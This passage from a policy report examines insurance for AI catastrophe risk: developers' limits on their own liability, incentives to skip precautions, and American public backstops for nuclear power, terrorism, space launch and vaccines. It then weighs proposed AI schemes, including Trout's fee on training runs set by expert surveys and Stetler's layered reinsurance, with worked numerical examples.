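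Developers can also shift losses to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to CSIS. A hospital that paid $200,000 over that period and lost $20 million because of the model could recover at most 1 per cent of its loss. The limit does not bind an injured patient who never signed the contract, but the patient may find it easier to sue the hospital than the developer.

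RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) is one of the few broad studies of this market by a group that sells no insurance. It examines AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws, and the policy forms that insurers had filed with state regulators. It found that misinformation dominated the incidents, while lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. It also identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different types of insurance, and concludes that businesses are adopting AI much faster than a consistent market for insuring it is forming.

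The incidents and lawsuits in RAND's study are a record of past harms, so they can't show how likely a catastrophe is. The insurance filings in the study come from the "admitted" market, where state regulators review insurers' forms. Large and unusual risks often go to specialist insurers outside that market, so the study is better evidence about ordinary businesses than about OpenAI or Anthropic.

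Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review. The company also says it may be unable to buy some AI cover at a reasonable price, or at all. A prospectus is a poor source for estimating a risk, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Still, the warning agrees with what brokers and insurers say, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to make itself look harder to insure than it is.

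### Why a developer may refuse a worthwhile precaution

The lack of insurance hurts victims after an accident. It can also make accidents more likely, because a judgment-proof developer does not bear the whole cost of the harm it risks.

Suppose an AI developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and a $300 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would reduce the expected damage by $500 million (0.5 per cent of $100 billion), for a net gain to society of $200 million. But if the owners have only $20 billion to lose, it would reduce their own expected loss by just $100 million (0.5 per cent of $20 billion), so they would decline to spend the $300 million.

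| What the owners could lose | Expected saving to the owners | Do they pay $300 million for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| $60 billion | $300 million | They break even |
| $100 billion or more | $500 million | Yes |

Full insurance could correct this. An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion would charge a developer that skipped the precaution at least $1 billion a year. If the insurer could check that the developer had taken the precaution, it could charge $500 million less, and the developer would spend $300 million on the precaution to get the discount. With only $300 million of cover, the discount would be worth about $1.5 million, and the developer would still skip the precaution.

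The largest developers now have much more than $20 billion to lose. Anthropic's November listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and added about $79 billion to its cash. Anthropic could pay for a $100 billion accident, so it would have good reason to take this precaution. The example better describes a smaller developer, or a large one after a fall in AI share prices.

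Even Anthropic would be judgment-proof in a worse disaster. Trout cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If a $1 billion precaution cut the chance of an accident that large from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, it would save society an expected $8 billion. Owners with $1.5 trillion at stake would save at most an expected $750 million, so they would refuse to pay for it.

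The owners stand to lose future profits as well as current assets. Trout's 2025 article discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this gives owners a "survival motive". A developer with $20 billion in assets and $50 billion in expected profits has $70 billion at stake. The precaution would save its owners $350 million, so they would buy it. But if the developer has a 50 per cent chance of running out of money anyway, the expected saving falls to about $175 million and they would not buy it. In the model, firms that mainly fear lawsuits may take more care than society needs, while those that mainly fear poor profits take too little. A developer that is losing money and racing its rivals is therefore more worrying than its size alone would suggest.

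Evans and Gilpatric would require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout objects that this could push weak firms closer to bankruptcy. He prefers insurance because an insurer can also set safety standards, inspect a developer and refuse to cover it. Insurance can serve this purpose only if someone is willing to sell it.

### Whether the market will grow as cyber insurance did

Insurance against hacking and data breaches began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and low limits. Insurers then excluded computer-related losses from ordinary policies, and specialists sold separate cover. Large breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers data on losses, and American cyber insurance premiums then grew to several billion dollars a year. AI insurers expect their market to develop the same way, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that individual companies could buy billions of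 dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry shares data and agrees on standards.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, are even less worried. CSIS quotes their view from May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies. Demand should also help. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90 per cent wanted cover for AI risks. But demand was higher among firms that had already suffered serious AI failures, which suggests that the firms most likely to make claims may be the most eager to buy.

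Many of the people making these forecasts have an interest in promoting them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which led the work on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, benefits when people worry about gaps in old policies and trust new ones. Some in the industry call its warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends the licensed private auditors that Fathom promotes.

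CSIS itself sees two limits to the comparison. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and businesses are adopting AI much faster. CSIS also argues that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others using the same software, whereas a defect in a popular AI model might. This overstates the difference, because cyber incidents can also hit many companies at once. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world in 2024.

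Insurers survived both events, but the cyber market grew partly by excluding the worst cases. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. If AI insurance develops in the same way, a company will be able to insure against a chatbot's bad advice long before a developer can insure against a national disaster. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a similar distinction in a 2026 study by the economist Martin Eling. He considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses insurable, but says that failures that hit many organisations at once and extreme events with little history are much harder to insure.

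### Whether the government has to step in

Governments have often taken on risks that insurers refused. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) treats this as the historical solution and recommends it for AI. But insurers' refusal to cover a risk justifies taxpayer coverage only if the activity is worth its full cost and the government can bear the risk better than the developer's owners can.

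A government has an advantage when the obstacle is capital. To cover the 1,000 companies that use the same model, a private insurer must have $10 billion available before anything goes wrong, so it charges each company $1 million. A government can borrow the $10 billion after the accident and repay it over decades, so it could charge closer to $100,000.

The government has much less of an advantage over private insurers when the obstacle is not knowing how likely an accident is. If it sets the premium for a 1 per cent chance and the true chance is 3 per cent, it will lose an average of $200 million a year. A private insurer that made the same mistake could go bankrupt, so it has a strong reason to investigate first. The government may know things that insurers don't, for example from classified tests, but being able to borrow does not make its estimates better.

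It is also doubtful that AI can't go ahead without more insurance. CSIS writes that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is "effectively prohibited". That can happen where lenders demand insurance, as when the loss of terrorism cover after 2001 stopped major construction projects. But OpenAI has become one of the world's most valuable companies with very little cover for AI risks. Ordinary businesses might be more cautious if more policies excluded AI risks, but they mostly need protection against moderate losses, and private insurers are starting to sell it.

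Developers can also raise more money privately. A rich developer can set aside its own funds, as Google and Microsoft already do through subsidiaries that insure only their parent companies. Developers could form a mutual insurer to cover one another. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest in normal years but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Even if these together fell short, the price investors demanded for bearing the risk would show how much they feared it. A developer that couldn't pay that price might have to change its plans, unless its work had large public benefits that its customers didn't pay for.

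Private money is limited, and an AI system could cause more damage than all the world's insurers and developers could pay for. A public backstop could cover losses beyond that limit, but only up to what the government could borrow or raise in taxes. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* acknowledges that governments are judgment-proof too when the risk is human extinction. No payment could compensate for extinction, so the only useful protection is prevention.

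## Liability backstops for nuclear power, terrorism, space launch and vaccines

The United States already has public schemes for four risks that private insurers would not fully cover: nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks, rocket launches and vaccine injuries. Proposals for an AI liability backstop usually start from one of them. For example, *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes cover modelled on the nuclear scheme. The four schemes use public money in very different ways.

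| | Who pays first | Who pays next | Where public money enters | What the industry gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Private insurers | All reactor owners, equally for each reactor | Only if Congress votes for it after an accident | Compulsory insurance and a promise to pay for other owners' accidents |
| Terrorism | The insurer, up to a deductible | The insurer and the Treasury together | The Treasury pays 80 per cent above the deductible | Insurers must offer the cover, and policyholders later repay some or all of the public money |
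| Space launch | The launch company's insurer | The government, up to a ceiling | Above the required insurance, if Congress provides the money | Insurance that also protects the government |
| Vaccines | A federal fund | The manufacturer, if the injured person turns down the fund's decision and sues | General taxes cover only injuries from before October 1988 | A tax on each dose |

### Nuclear power

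In the 1950s, insurers would sell a nuclear plant at most $60 million of liability cover, and utilities did not want to build plants that could bankrupt them. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a plant's owner bought the $60 million of cover and the government promised to pay the next $500 million of damages. The act capped total liability at $560 million.

The owner paid the government a yearly fee of $30 for each thousand kilowatts of a reactor's thermal power. The owner of a large, 3,000-megawatt reactor therefore paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. At that rate, the government would break even if each such reactor had a $500 million accident about once every 5,600 years. Nobody knew the true accident rate, and the fee did not depend on it, so the owner of a badly run reactor paid the same as the owner of a well-run one of equal power.

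In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal indemnity for large reactors with a system in which owners insure one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, describes the current version in NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

1. The owner buys $500 million of private cover for each site, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, owners share the excess equally among the 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor. This layer holds about $15 billion.
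3. If a court decides that claims may exceed both layers, owners pay up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. If that money runs out too, Congress has committed itself to deciding whether victims need more help.

After a $10 billion accident, the insurers would pay $500 million and owners would pay $100 million for each reactor. The charge is the same for every large reactor, so the company that caused the accident would pay no more per reactor than the others (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Owners pay in annual instalments, according to the American Nuclear Society. The yearly limit is currently about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the maximum charge would take more than six years.

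The first three layers total about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability. Price-Anderson no longer guarantees any public money for large commercial reactors, though people often describe it as government insurance, as Cowen did when he interviewed Altman. Above $16.3 billion, the backstop is an expectation that Congress would help the victims.

The 2011 Fukushima accident shows how much that expectation could matter. The plant's operator has paid more than ¥10 trillion (roughly $70 billion) in compensation, and could do so only because the Japanese government kept it solvent. Americans would have few other sources of compensation, since ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. The Act runs until the end of 2065.

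### Terrorism

Before September 2001, most commercial insurance policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. When insurers withdrew this cover, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, which may decline it, and makes the Treasury the insurers' reinsurer.

*Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (Federal Insurance Office, US Treasury, 2026) sets out the conditions under which the Treasury shares insurers' losses. The Treasury secretary must first certify that an attack was terrorism, and can't certify one that caused less than $5 million in insured losses. The industry's losses from certified attacks that year must also exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the programme covers, and the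 Treasury pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above that. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.

Suppose an insurer that collected $1 billion in premiums loses $1.2 billion in an attack. Its deductible is $200 million. Of the remaining $1 billion, the Treasury pays $800 million and the insurer pays $200 million, so the insurer bears $400 million altogether.

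The government charges no premium for this protection in advance. It collects afterwards, through a surcharge on all commercial policies of the covered types, including those of businesses that declined terrorism insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), the Treasury takes the industry's total losses or a threshold ($58.7 billion for 2026), whichever is lower, and subtracts what insurers paid themselves. It must then recover 140 per cent of the difference.

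If the insurer in the example were the only one with losses, the Treasury would pay out $800 million and have to collect $1.12 billion. For an attack of this size, the backstop works like a loan to the insurer that other companies' customers help to repay. If an attack caused $100 billion in losses and insurers and the Treasury each paid half, the Treasury would have to recover only about $12 billion. The secretary could also choose to recover some of the remaining $38 billion, but only through a surcharge of no more than 3 per cent.

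Linking the deductible to premiums creates a problem with captives, which are in-house insurers like those of Google and Microsoft. A captive with $10 million in premiums has a deductible of just $2 million. If it lost $500 million, the Treasury would pay about $398 million.

Each year the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack, which in 2025 was set in Newark, New Jersey. Insurers estimated total losses of about $1.5 billion, of which the Treasury would pay $281 million. Captives would receive $276 million of that, while large domestic insurers would receive nothing because their losses fell within their deductibles. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program*, calls for special rules to stop captives gaming the scheme.

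The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June to extend it through 2034 and raise the certification threshold to $10 million from 2029, according to Snape in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*. The Senate passed its own extension on 28 September without opposition. The two chambers still had to reconcile their bills, Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*.

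### Space launch

A company that wants a launch licence must insure against the "maximum probable loss" to the public and to government property, under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates this figure from factors such as the rocket's path and the number of people beneath it. For injuries and damage to the public, the FAA aims for an amount that losses would exceed only once in 10 million launches. The company never has to buy more than $500 million of this cover.

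The U.S. Code's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* allows the government to pay successful claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion plus inflation since 1989, or roughly $4 billion today. The government can pay only if Congress has provided the money or authorises the payment.

Suppose the FAA requires $200 million of insurance and a rocket then causes $5 billion of damage. The insurer would pay $200 million. If Congress approved the money, the government could pay about $4 billion, and the launch company would owe the remaining $800 million or so. If Congress did not, the company would owe $4.8 billion. An investor who wants certainty would therefore value this backstop less than the terrorism scheme, under which the Treasury can pay without a new vote.

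Launch companies must also include the government in their insurance, and they and their customers agree not to sue one another over their own losses. The government has reason to want this protection because a 1972 treaty requires the United States to compensate other countries if an American company's rocket causes damage on their territory, even if nobody was at fault.

SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that a defence bill would extend the launch indemnity from September 2025 to September 2028. The bill became law that month.

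### Vaccines

In the early 1980s, families sued the makers of a combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, which they blamed for brain damage in children. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress feared shortages and passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986.

Someone injured by a covered vaccine must now apply to a federal programme before suing the manufacturer. The applicant doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault. For listed injuries that begin within a set time after vaccination, officials presume that the vaccine was the cause. In other cases, the applicant must prove to a judge called a special master that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme pays medical costs and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. An applicant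 who rejects the decision can still sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the Act bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed its vaccine differently.

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella dose is taxed $2.25. Like the early nuclear fee, the tax is easy to calculate and does not depend on safety. A vaccine that caused twice as many injuries as another would be taxed the same amount per dose if it prevented the same number of diseases.

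The Covid-19 vaccines came under a separate programme for emergencies, which protects manufacturers more and injured people less. It covers only serious injuries, pays nothing for pain and suffering, and normally gives people one year to apply. By mid-2025 people had filed more than 13,000 claims related to Covid-19, and the programme had compensated only a few dozen.

### Claims paid and public cost

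Only the vaccine scheme has paid many claims. By 2025 it had awarded more than $5 billion to roughly 12,000 people, and its fund still held more than $4 billion. In recent years it has compensated about one person for every million doses. At an average of about $400,000 per person, that comes to about 40 cents a dose, which the tax has more than covered.

Compensation has been harder to get than Congress intended. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom concluded in 2015 that cases had become slow and adversarial, much like the lawsuits they were meant to replace.

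The largest nuclear claim arose from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to the NRC, private insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They had people in place to help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters gave families cash for living expenses, and some families returned what they didn't use. Other reactor owners have never had to pay the shared charge.

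The terrorism and launch schemes have cost the public almost nothing. No Treasury secretary has certified an attack, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026). Insurers other than captives have earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003. The government has never paid a claim under its launch indemnity.

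Despite these results, the promises could still be expensive. If the chance of a terrorist attack large enough to require Treasury payments were 3 per cent a year, there would be a 48 per cent chance of seeing none in 24 years. A single such attack could cost the Treasury tens of billions of dollars.

The terrorism scheme has made insurance easier to buy. The share of policies that include terrorism cover rose from 27 per cent in 2003 to about 60 per cent in 2006, and was 76 per cent in 2025. But the share of the total amount of businesses' property cover that includes terrorism fell from 51 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2025, so much of the damage from an attack could be uninsured. Nuclear plants and launch companies avoid this problem because they can't get a licence without insurance.

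Congress created the terrorism programme as a three-year measure to give insurers time to develop their own solution. Insurers have since taken on more of the risk. Between 2015 and 2020 the federal share fell from 85 to 80 per cent, and the industry-wide loss that triggers Treasury payments doubled to $200 million. But the Congressional Research Service sees little sign of a lasting private replacement, and GAO, Congress's audit agency, expects that insurers would limit their cover or leave some markets without the programme.

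### Whether the schemes are hidden subsidies

A government can subsidise an industry without ever paying a claim, as Fannie Mae's cheap borrowing showed. Critics of nuclear power have long made this argument about Price-Anderson. *Inadequate Accident Insurance*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group Clamshell Alliance, calls the limit on owners' liability "clearly a subsidy".

Economists mostly agree that the liability limit is a subsidy but disagree about its size. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

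The estimates vary so much because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is. Suppose the worst accident would cost $100 billion more than the liability limit. If a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, the limit is worth $10 million a year to the reactor's owner. If the chance is 1 in a million, it is worth $100,000.

Even if the lower estimates are right, the industry may have needed the Act. An owner who would be ruined by an accident, or a bank that would lose its loan, may refuse to go ahead even when the average yearly cost is small. The early indemnity could therefore have been worth far more to the industry than its expected cost to taxpayers. Supporters and critics agree that it helped get plants built, but they disagree about whether the public should have carried that risk for a private industry.

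The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing upfront for reinsurance, although policyholders may repay the government later. In 2025, separate terrorism policies without federal support cost about a fifth more on average than those with it, which gives a rough indication of the programme's value. The Federal Insurance Office warns that the policies without support may also have provided more cover, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the backstop.

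Of the four schemes, the vaccine one is the least like a subsidy in normal years, because the tax pays for the awards. Manufacturers still gain from facing fewer lawsuits, but vaccines also protect people who never receive them, so the public has a better reason to share the risks of vaccines than those of a product that benefits only its buyers.

### Whether the schemes have made accidents less likely

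Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts prevent more losses than moral hazard causes. Critics of regulation by insurance reply that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers, or settle for safety checks that exist only on paper. Among these four schemes, nuclear power is the main test of whether insurance has this net effect.

Reddy argues in a blog post that the nuclear backstop has succeeded. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the private cover, sends engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. It is the only such pool, so it has no rival to undercut. The shared charge gives each owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Reddy thinks it helped persuade owners to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body, in 1979.

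The shared charge was probably a minor reason, because in 1979 it was only $5 million per reactor, far less than owners could lose if the public turned against nuclear power after Three Mile Island. Even today the incentive is small for any one owner. If an inspection cut the yearly chance of a maximum charge by 1 in 10,000, it would save an expected $15,800 per reactor each year. The total for all 95 reactors would be $1.5 million, which could justify a common inspection body but not separate checks by each owner.

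Owners also have a lot to lose at their own plants. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what insurers paid to the public. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage at each site, which the nuclear companies' own mutual insurer provides. The mutual bases its premiums partly on the Institute's safety ratings, so its pricing rewards careful owners, unlike the equal charge after an accident.

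American reactors became more reliable, with automatic emergency shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and owners wanted to avoid expensive shutdowns regardless of insurance. The evidence is consistent with insurance having helped, but it doesn't show how much.

There is less reason to credit the other schemes with preventing harm. A business can protect its building from terrorists, but terrorism cover is usually a small part of a larger policy, so any discount for doing so would be small. A launch company can reduce its required insurance by choosing a safer flight path, but the FAA's licence already limits danger to the public. For vaccines, much of the prevention has come from surveillance. In 1999, officials recommended suspending use of a rotavirus vaccine less than a year after its approval,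 when reports linked it to a bowel obstruction in infants, and the manufacturer then withdrew it.

### What would carry over to AI

The same basic arrangement could work for AI, with private insurance paying first, the industry next, and the government only for what remained. The government could recover some of its money later, as it would under the terrorism programme. A shared charge would have to be much larger per company, because there are so few leading developers. Five developers would each have to pledge $3 billion to match the $15 billion that owners pledge across 95 reactors. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would each owe $3.75 billion to raise the same total.

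AI companies might be worse at monitoring one another than nuclear companies are. Most American utilities had regional monopolies when they set up their safety institute, so they could share information without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and have valuable secrets. An accident might also leave a developer's data centres undamaged, so the developer would lack the strong interest a reactor owner has in protecting its own plant.

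The annual exercise of estimating losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks would be easier to copy, and Carpenter and colleagues propose one for AI catastrophes. The 2026 terrorism scenario already resembles such a catastrophe, with terrorists exploding a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers could estimate the cost of a similar failure caused by AI, although their estimates would be little help in judging how likely it was.

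Physical location is a bigger difference. Nuclear plants stand at a few dozen known sites that inspectors can visit, and damage from an accident spreads outward from one place. There are only a few leading AI developers, but copies of their models run in many data centres and inside thousands of customers' systems. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't find all the copies.

Nuclear insurers also know in broad terms what they are insuring against. Reactor designs change slowly, and a release of radiation can be measured. AI models change much faster. They could cause harm through hacking, bad medical advice or help with a biological weapon, and that harm would often depend on another person's decision as well. The FAA can estimate a launch's maximum probable loss because it knows what the rocket could hit, but nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a new model.

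A public scheme also needs a clear test of which events it covers. The terrorism programme would cover some AI-assisted attacks, but only if people carried them out to coerce the public or the government. It would not cover losses from a criminal gang that used AI only to steal money, or from an AI agent that shut down a payments network by mistake. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, asks whether the certification rules suit even cyberterrorism. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wants a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber risks. The vaccine scheme addresses the question of coverage with a list of presumed injuries, but that list relies on medical evidence about harms that have already happened many times.

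The nuclear, launch and vaccine schemes also rely on a regulator that licenses the activity. The NRC can stop an uninsured reactor from operating, the FAA can refuse a launch, and the Food and Drug Administration can reject a vaccine. No American agency has such power over AI models in general. The terrorism programme works through insurers, which the states already regulate, so it does not need to license the businesses it ultimately protects. Copying it for AI would require less new legal authority but would give the government less say over how developers prevent accidents.

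## Designs for a public liability backstop for AI

Cristian Trout wants an AI backstop to charge developers for the danger they create, unlike the early federal fee for nuclear plants, which depended on a reactor's size and not on how safely its owner ran it. Other proposals rely more on layers of private money, an insurer the developers jointly own, or the courts.

### A fee for each training run

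Trout's scheme, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, would cover disasters too large for private insurers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* describes how it would work:

1. A developer must join if it trains a model with more than a set amount of "effective compute". This is the number of arithmetic operations in the training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the training method is.
2. Each year the government surveys experts, including developers' own staff, about how likely a model of a given size is to cause a particular disaster within a given time.
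3. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security estimates how much harm each disaster would do.
4. The developer pays a fee for every large training run. It can't start one unless it took part in the latest survey.
5. The government promises to pay the damages if a covered disaster happens. It spends the fees on public programmes related to AI, including safety research.

Suppose the experts estimate a 1 in 5,000 chance that a training run will lead to a $500 billion disaster. A fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million. If the developer adds safeguards that persuade the experts to lower their estimate to 1 in 10,000, the fee falls to $50 million. The developer therefore gains if the safeguards cost less than $50 million, even if the developer could never pay for the disaster.

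Trout recommends that the fee depend on effective compute, but does not give an exact formula. If it depended only on effective compute, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for models that used the same amount, and he criticizes the nuclear fee for this fault. To reward safeguards, the survey would have to cover individual developers, and the experts would have to know what each one does. A fee set at training also can't reflect how customers later use the model.

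Trout calls the government the insurer of last resort in this scheme. Under Tyler Cowen's distinction, the government is closer to an insurer of first resort for the largest risks, because it sets the price and deals directly with the developer. Trout prefers an indemnity to reinsurance because reinsurance would put a private insurer between the government and the company whose behaviour it wants to change.

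If the programme spends the fees as they come in, it also builds up no reserve. Taxpayers would then have to pay the whole $500 billion after a disaster, because the fees would have taxed risk without setting money aside for victims.

### Paying experts for honest answers

A developer knows more about its new model than the government does, and has a reason to understate the danger. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what share of the other experts will choose each answer. The expert then earns an information score for the answer:

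information score = ln(actual share who gave that answer ÷ average predicted share)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean. Suppose the survey asks whether a model has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and 40 per cent of experts answer yes. If the average predictions were 25 per cent for yes and 75 per cent for no, everyone who said yes scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and everyone who said no scores ln(0.60/0.75) = –0.22. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

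Experts also earn a prediction score. For each possible answer, the government multiplies the actual share by ln(predicted share ÷ actual share), and adds up the results. An expert who predicted 25 per cent yes and 75 per cent no loses about 0.05, while one who predicted perfectly loses nothing. The government converts the combined score into money, presumably adding a flat payment so that nobody loses by taking part.

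Rewarding surprisingly common answers encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will usually expect more yes answers than a colleague who believes it is low. That expert therefore expects the average prediction for yes to be too low and an honest yes to score well. Prelec showed that an expert can expect to score highest by answering honestly if the expert believes enough others will be honest and has no other reason to lie.

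Developers have another reason to lie, because a high estimate raises their fees. Trout suggests making the survey payments very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Ignoring its answers would remove its reason to understate its own risk but give it a reason to exaggerate its rivals'. He would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber the developers' staff. He would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers modestly, and ban participants from polling the experts shortly before the official survey, because if the results leaked, everyone would know what to predict.

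These rules would be hard to enforce in a small field, where many independent experts have worked for a developer or might want to. Twenty employees among 200 respondents could not change the result much by themselves. But if half of the other 180 avoided answers that might offend a future employer, they could change it a lot, without any agreement that a whistleblower could report.

Even when experts answer honestly, the Bayesian Truth Serum can reward a mistake that most of them share, because it compares their answers with one another and never with events. In the earlier example, if the true chance of the $500 billion disaster were 1 in 1,000, the fee should have been $500 million instead of $100 million. The public would have given the developer $400 million of free protection on a single training run, and the developer would have spent too little on safety. An estimate that was too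 high would discourage useful models. Since large disasters are rare, the government might not discover either error for decades. Trout calls for more tests of the method, which is reason enough to try it on a small budget before basing billions of dollars in fees on it.

### Matching what developers spend on safety research

Trout wants some of the fees to return to the industry as money for safety research. Each developer benefits from research that its rivals pay for, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Quadratic funding, which Trout calls quadratic financing, tries to solve this by adding public money to private gifts according to how many contributors support a project:

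total funding = (√gift 1 + √gift 2 + … + √gift n)²

If four developers each give $1 million to a project, the total in millions is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16, so the government adds $12 million to the developers' $4 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the total is (√4)² = 4, so the government adds nothing. Wide support suggests that the research will help the whole industry, while a company that is alone in wanting a project can pay for it.

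A developer could also exploit the formula by posing as several contributors. If it secretly passed its $4 million through four research institutes, it would collect the $12 million. Two developers could also give to each other's favourite projects just to attract public money. Trout mentions both dangers. A government could police five developers fairly easily, but Trout would also let partner institutions contribute, so the government would have to trace the source of their money.

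Matching can also cost more than the fees bring in. If five developers each gave $60 million, the government would owe $1.2 billion of the project's $1.5 billion. The programme would need a ceiling on its payments, which weakens the incentive to give. Matching would also let companies that want lower fees choose the research, so work that might reveal new dangers, and raise the fees, could be underfunded.

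### Three layers and a $60 billion accident

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a design with less government involvement in everyday pricing. Developers of the most capable models would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme ones. Stetler wants the conditions for cover to change as safety standards improve, and presents this as an alternative to licensing rules based on predictions of which models will be dangerous. But compulsory insurance would itself need something like a licence, as it does for nuclear plants.

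To see how the layers would share a loss, suppose that five developers belong to a scheme with hypothetical limits, and one of them causes $60 billion of damage to other people. In this example, the pool helps pay for catastrophes as well as recurring losses.

| Who pays | Which part of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | First $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Industry pool | Next $8 billion | $8 billion |
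| Federal government | Next $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Nobody under the scheme | Above $50 billion | $10 billion |

If the five developers share the pool's $8 billion payment equally, each owes $1.6 billion, including the one that caused the accident. If that developer goes bankrupt and pays nothing, the other four owe $2 billion each. The government could later recover its $40 billion, without interest, by charging the industry $2 billion a year for 20 years. That would protect taxpayers, but most of the developers paying would have done nothing wrong.

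The order of payment determines whom the scheme protects. Suppose the developer at fault has $30 billion left after paying into the pool. Under the limits above, it pays the last $10 billion and keeps $20 billion, while taxpayers pay $40 billion. If it had to use its own money before the federal layer began, it would pay $30 billion and taxpayers would pay $20 billion. The victims receive the full $60 billion either way. The first version mainly protects the developer's owners, while the second is a backstop for victims and leaves the owners with as much reason to be careful as before.

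Developers and their investors will prefer the first version. They can argue, as utilities did about nuclear plants in the 1950s, that nobody will finance a company that one accident could bankrupt. So far that argument is weak for the largest AI developers, which have raised enormous sums with almost no insurance.

### When a limit on liability becomes a shield

In the example, who bears the $10 billion above the federal layer depends on whether the developer remains liable for it. If it does, it pays what it can. With only $4 billion, it would leave the victims to bear the other $6 billion. But if Congress has capped the industry's liability at $50 billion, as it caps the nuclear industry's at the money in that industry's scheme, the victims lose all $10 billion even if the developer could pay.

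A limit on a developer's insurance does not require a limit on its liability, though the two are easy to confuse in negotiations. Every policy has a limit because the insurer has to know the most it could owe. A government could require developers to carry $50 billion of cover and still hold them fully liable for damages above that amount.

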